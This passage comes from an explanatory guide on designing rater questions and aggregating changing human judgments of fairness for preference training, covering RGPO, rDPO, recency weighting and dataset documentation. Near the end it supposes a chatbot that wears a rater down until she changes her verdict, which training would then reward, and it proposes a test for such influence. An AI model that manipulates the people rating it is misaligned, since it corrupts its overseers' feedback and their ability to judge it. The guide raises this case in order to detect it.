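2. Ask separately about the procedure and the result. Otherwise two raters who agree about both may give different answers.
3. State that the analyst approves 58 of every 100 applicants *and* refuses 42. Raters then see both descriptions, whichever one they would have reacted to.
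4. Add relevant facts that favour each side. Raters who don't know why Ana missed her payments, or how much missed payments matter, will fill the gaps with their own assumptions. People who disagree about the case should choose these facts together.
5. Add "I can't decide" and ask why. This separates a close call from missing information and from having no view.
6. Ask for a reason after the verdict, and keep both answers if the rater changes it. The first answer is then free of any effect of looking for reasons, and the second shows whether reflection mattered.
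7. Show the two replies on a later screen and ask which one explains its verdict more clearly. The team can then decide how much clarity should count, which a single click on "better" would not allow.

The first screen now reads:

> A credit analyst turned down Ana's application for a $5,000 loan. The analyst approves 58 of every 100 applicants and refuses 42. Ana missed two payments on another loan last year, while she was in hospital. The analyst did not ask why. Among past borrowers with two missed payments, 20 of every 100 failed to repay, compared with 5 of every 100 other borrowers. Was the way the analyst decided fair? Was it fair that Ana did not get the loan? For each question, choose "fair", "unfair" or "I can't decide". If you can't decide, is it because the considerations are balanced, you need more information, or you have no view?

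The second screen asks what mattered most to the rater and allows changes.

Each step has a reason, but the new version still needs testing. The team could randomly assign raters to the old or new question about the decision and ask them the same question again two days later. The team should count a move between "fair" and "I can't decide" as a change. Otherwise the new version could look more stable only because raters who waver no longer give a verdict.

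## Decide what to do with answers that still change

Suppose the team asks 100 raters the rewritten question about Ana's loan, asks them again two days later, and 14 change their answers. The team can't use statistics alone to decide which answers to train on, because that depends on why it asked the raters.

### What the rater's answer is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they judge cases as the system's designers would. Under *evidence*, they help the designers learn something, such as a fact or what a community believes. Under *authority*, they represent the public and therefore decide how the system should behave, and the developer accepts their decision even if it disagrees with them.

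Developers have used raters in different roles, often without saying so. Coyne classes the raters in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper as an extension of the developers' judgment, since the researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and preferred applicants who agreed with them. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's paper from the same year were closer to a source of evidence, because the company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

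Being a crowdworker might lead a rater to say that a platform must pay for work it rejects. If her job is to apply the company's policy, and that policy does not require payment, her answer is an error. If the team wants to know how often platforms reject good work, her stake is a reason for caution, though her experience makes her worth listening to. If the team wants to know what the public thinks, her opinion is part of what it is measuring, whatever her motive.

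If raters have authority over what counts as fair, her answer is a legitimate vote, much like a taxpayer's vote on income tax. But 70% of the raters in the platform example did this kind of work, so the group doesn't represent the public and its majority has no authority. Coyne also limits authority over a word like "harmful" to reasonable views of what is harmful, and the same limit presumably applies to "fair". That limit allows the vote of a worker who sincerely thinks unpaid work is unfair and excludes the vote of one who thinks her side is wrong but votes for it anyway, even though both give the same answer.

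The rater's role also affects what a team may do with a changed answer. Giving less weight to raters who waver makes sense when they are supplying evidence about a fact. It is hard to justify when they have the authority to decide, since an election counts every vote equally, however unsure the voter was. Voters can also change their minds until the vote closes, so the team should set a deadline and count the last answer each rater gives before it.

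Coyne would use evidence where a standard settles the question, and extension or authority where no standard does and reasonable people persistently disagree. One case can involve all three roles. Whether postcodes predict repayment is a factual question, and whether most people object to lenders using them is a question about the community. The company or a representative group should decide whether a model should tell Ana that the bank treated her unfairly. Coyne recommends collecting these judgments separately, with different raters and instructions.

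### Seven treatments

A rater who answers unfair, fair, fair, fair, unfair counts as "fair" by majority, "unfair" by latest answer and 60% "fair" by average. Each treatment of changed answers depends on an assumption:

| Treatment | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Discard the answers | They contain no information, and the remaining raters still represent the right people |
| Give them less weight | The team can identify unreliable answers without simply penalising minority views |
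| Keep the latest answer | The rater learned something or thought further, and was not just tired |
| Average the answers | The rater's view stayed the same, and the errors cancel out |
| Ask again | The rater has a view, or can form one, that further answers will reveal |
| Keep the full spread | The variation is part of what the model should learn, and the training method can use it |
| Leave the question out of training | Something else, such as a written policy, will guide the model on it |

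If a team removes every question about rent because the answers still change, the model will still answer users who ask about rent, using whatever it learned from questions about loans and wages.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, combines several of these treatments. It needs more than one rater per comparison and works as follows:

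1. Record each vote as A, B or a tie.
2. For each comparison, estimate the probability that the true preference is A, B or a tie, given the votes and each rater's estimated accuracy.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater votes A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, B or a tie.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the estimates settle. A rater's reliability is their average chance of giving the right answer across the three possible truths.
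5. Label each comparison with its most probable preference, and drop it if that is a tie.
6. Give a comparison more weight in training when its raters agree, with reliable raters counting for more.

Suppose three raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and two who are right 80% of the time choose B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds for B are (0.8/0.2)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or about 16 to 3.4. B therefore has an 83% chance of being right and becomes the label, although A won the vote. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, this comparison gets a weight of 0.50, while a unanimous one gets 0.88. The formula always gives a weight between 0.5 and 1, so a comparison that splits the raters evenly still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

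Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods and tested it with two language models, two datasets and three measures of reply quality. It improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 significantly, and slightly worsened the other four. For example, it raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with Direct Preference Optimization from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the agreement weights, so most of the gain came from relabelling and dropping comparisons. Simply removing the comparisons raters were least confident about gave 45.2%.

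RGPO drops many comparisons. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, it classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Those raters judged helpfulness, where losing close comparisons may do little harm. In a fairness dataset, though, the contested comparisons may be the reason for collecting the data.

The method also depends on most raters not sharing a bias. Suppose seven workers and three buyers judge many comparisons about pay. Each worker chooses the reply that favours workers 90% of the time, and each buyer does so 30% of the time. That reply wins the majority vote in nearly every comparison, so the method can estimate that workers are about 90% reliable and buyers about 30%. It would then treat buyers as wrong 70% of the time and count a buyer's vote for the buyers' side as evidence for the workers' side. Including questions about other topics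 would raise the buyers' estimated reliability, but the workers would still outvote them on pay.

A team could instead estimate a reliability score for each rater from questions in which nobody has a stake. It could then use those scores to weight raters within each side and decide openly how much each side should count. It should also check how many answers each score is based on, because the raters with extremely low scores in MultiPref had mostly judged very few comparisons.

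### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a version of Direct Preference Optimization for labels that flip at random. Training normally minimises a loss, which is larger the more the model disagrees with the recorded label. Their method, rDPO, also subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for recorded label − e × loss for reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

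If some labels have flipped, rDPO's corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the original labels. The flip rate must be below 50%, the same for every comparison, and either known or tuned on other data. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO achieved an average reward of 0.99 and ordinary training achieved 0.88. Ordinary training on clean labels also achieved 0.99.

Xu and colleagues object that a single flip rate is unrealistic because errors depend on what raters are judging. Even when the flips are random, knowing the rate may not be enough to make up for them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 30% of labels at random and compared the trained models with one trained on clean labels. The win rate against the clean-label model was 34.5% for ordinary training and 40.0% for rDPO, which was given the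 true flip rate.

Their own method reached 55.1%. It gives each comparison its own weight and can reverse a label that the model strongly contradicts, but it relies on most labels being right. In simulations where flips depended on an irrelevant feature, it reduced the error in the direction of the learned preference only from 0.591 to 0.566. Training on correct labels gave an error of 0.153. Such flips can also make a correction harmful. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that Dr.DPO, another method for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary training when at least 20% of labels flipped to favour shorter replies.

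Correcting for flipped answers is risky with fairness data. In the rent example, 61% of the pooled votes were that the rise was unfair. Assuming a flip rate of 15%, the correction raises this to 66%, even if the majority exists only because the team recruited more tenants than landlords.

### Giving recent choices more weight

If opinions have changed over the years, old labels are out of date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by multiplying the loss for each choice by a factor that shrinks as the choice ages. At 0.95 per time step, a choice loses about half its weight in 14 steps. The method needs a date for every choice, enough data from each period and a limit on how much preferences can drift. It also assumes that the developer wants to follow present preferences.

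The method was up to 20% more accurate than standard training in tests with simulated drift, and about as accurate when nothing had changed. But the researchers created the drift by switching between automatic scorers or blending opinions from different countries, so the tests don't show that a real person's later judgment is better. Son and colleagues also count a change in who answers as a source of drift. If a team surveys tenants in spring and landlords in autumn, the method will favour the landlords' answers even if nobody has changed their mind.

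### The earlier answer or the later one

There is a good case for using people's later answers when they work out what matters to them while making choices, as Keswani and colleagues think some participants in the kidney study may have done. People may also learn from acting on an answer. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again after a related event, such as a travel booking. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Ratings of trust changed (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said they had checked other sources or revisited their options. The study had only eight participants and covered several rated qualities, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. Still, someone who has checked a chatbot's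 claims might plausibly be a better judge of them.

Later answers can also be worse. A tired rater may stop considering Ana's stay in hospital and look only at her missed payments. The system may also have caused the change. Suppose Ana first calls the refusal unfair, then calls it fair after a week of talking to a chatbot that defends lenders. Training on her second answer would reward the chatbot for changing her mind, whether it gave her a good argument or wore her down.

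A team can test for this influence by having half of 200 raters discuss the case with the model between their two answers. If 25 of those 100 raters move towards the model's view, compared with 8 of the other 100, the conversations probably caused most of the movement. The team still has to decide whether the arguments were good. It could ask raters what changed their minds, then have people who disagree about the case judge whether those reasons are relevant.

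Keswani and colleagues think the right treatment depends on why people change their answers. If someone's view has really changed, a team can give their recent answers more weight. Methods for noisy labels are better suited to random changes. People who are still forming a view may need to judge more cases before anyone trains a model on their answers. Others may have a view but weigh many considerations each time, and a team could show them their conflicting answers.

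When a rater gives no reason for changing an answer, the team has no reason to prefer either answer and should keep both. If the rater names a relevant fact or consideration they had missed, the later answer is the better choice, provided they still hold it after a break.

### Four questions with the same result

Suppose 60% of raters answer "unfair" to each of four questions. The totals are identical, but further tests could reveal four different situations:

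| What the answers do | Test and result | Action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at random | Repeat the same question: 20 of 100 raters switch, 10 in each direction | Average repeated answers or correct for the flip rate | Close cases may have a higher flip rate than the average used |
| Follow the wording | Assign two equivalent wordings at random: 70% say "unfair" with one and 50% with the other | Rewrite and retest the question; meanwhile, use both wordings equally and report the gap | The wordings may differ in a relevant fact |
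| Follow interest | Compare people with opposite stakes: 75% of tenants and 45% of landlords say "unfair" | Use raters with no stake or report each side separately; if raters have authority, make the sample representative | The team may lose what affected people know |
| Stay fixed while people disagree | Run all three tests: 97 of 100 raters repeat their answer, and neither wording nor stake makes a clear difference | Keep the 60:40 split, and let a representative group or a written policy decide what the model says | Raters may mean different things by "fair" |

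The team cannot distinguish self-interest from settled disagreement by repeating a question, so it also needs to know what stake each rater has in the answer. When a question fails more than one test, it makes sense to fix the wording first, since tenants and landlords may disagree only because they interpret an ambiguous phrase differently.

Keeping a 60:40 split in the data doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect it. In the idealised training example, the same split led the model to choose the more popular reply 98% of the time. If the company wants users to hear that people disagree, it has to include replies that mention the disagreement and train the model to prefer them.

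### What the documentation should report

Someone who receives the finished dataset can't repeat these decisions unless the team records them. An entry for the question about Ana might look like this:

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Role of the raters | Evidence of what adults in one country consider fair |
| Recruitment and exclusions | 400 people from an online panel, minus 20 who failed attention checks |
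| Stakes | Past loan refusal: 31%; job in lending: 4% |
| Elicitation design | Full text of both wordings, order of screens, answer options, pay and time limit |
| First answers about the result | 52% fair, 36% unfair, 12% undecided |
| Repeated answers | 100 raters after two days; 14 changed, of whom 6 moved to "fair", 5 to "unfair" and 3 to "I can't decide" |
| Treatment | First answers, used as shares, with no reliability weights |
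| Effect of another choice | Without people who had a past loan refusal, "fair" rises to 57% |

The role affects who is responsible for the result. Coyne warns that a developer may appear to hand responsibility to independent raters while keeping control of their answers. For example, a company shouldn't say that the public chose its model's values if it removed raters who disagreed with its staff.

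The team should also release the individual answers, each with a rater code, the date, the response time and the position of the replies on the screen. HelpSteer2, the second dataset that Huang and colleagues used, has no rater codes, so they had to treat the first score for every item as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. This may have made their reliability estimates less accurate.

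*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average preference of anonymous raters from their choices and response times. The method can partly replace rater codes, but it can't show whether tenants and landlords disagree.

Detailed records can identify raters, especially when they combine a person's job, town and history of loan refusals. The team can publish broad categories and give the full records only to researchers who agree to protect them. Before raters answer, the team should tell them how their records will be shared, because someone who fears that a lender will see their answers may answer differently.
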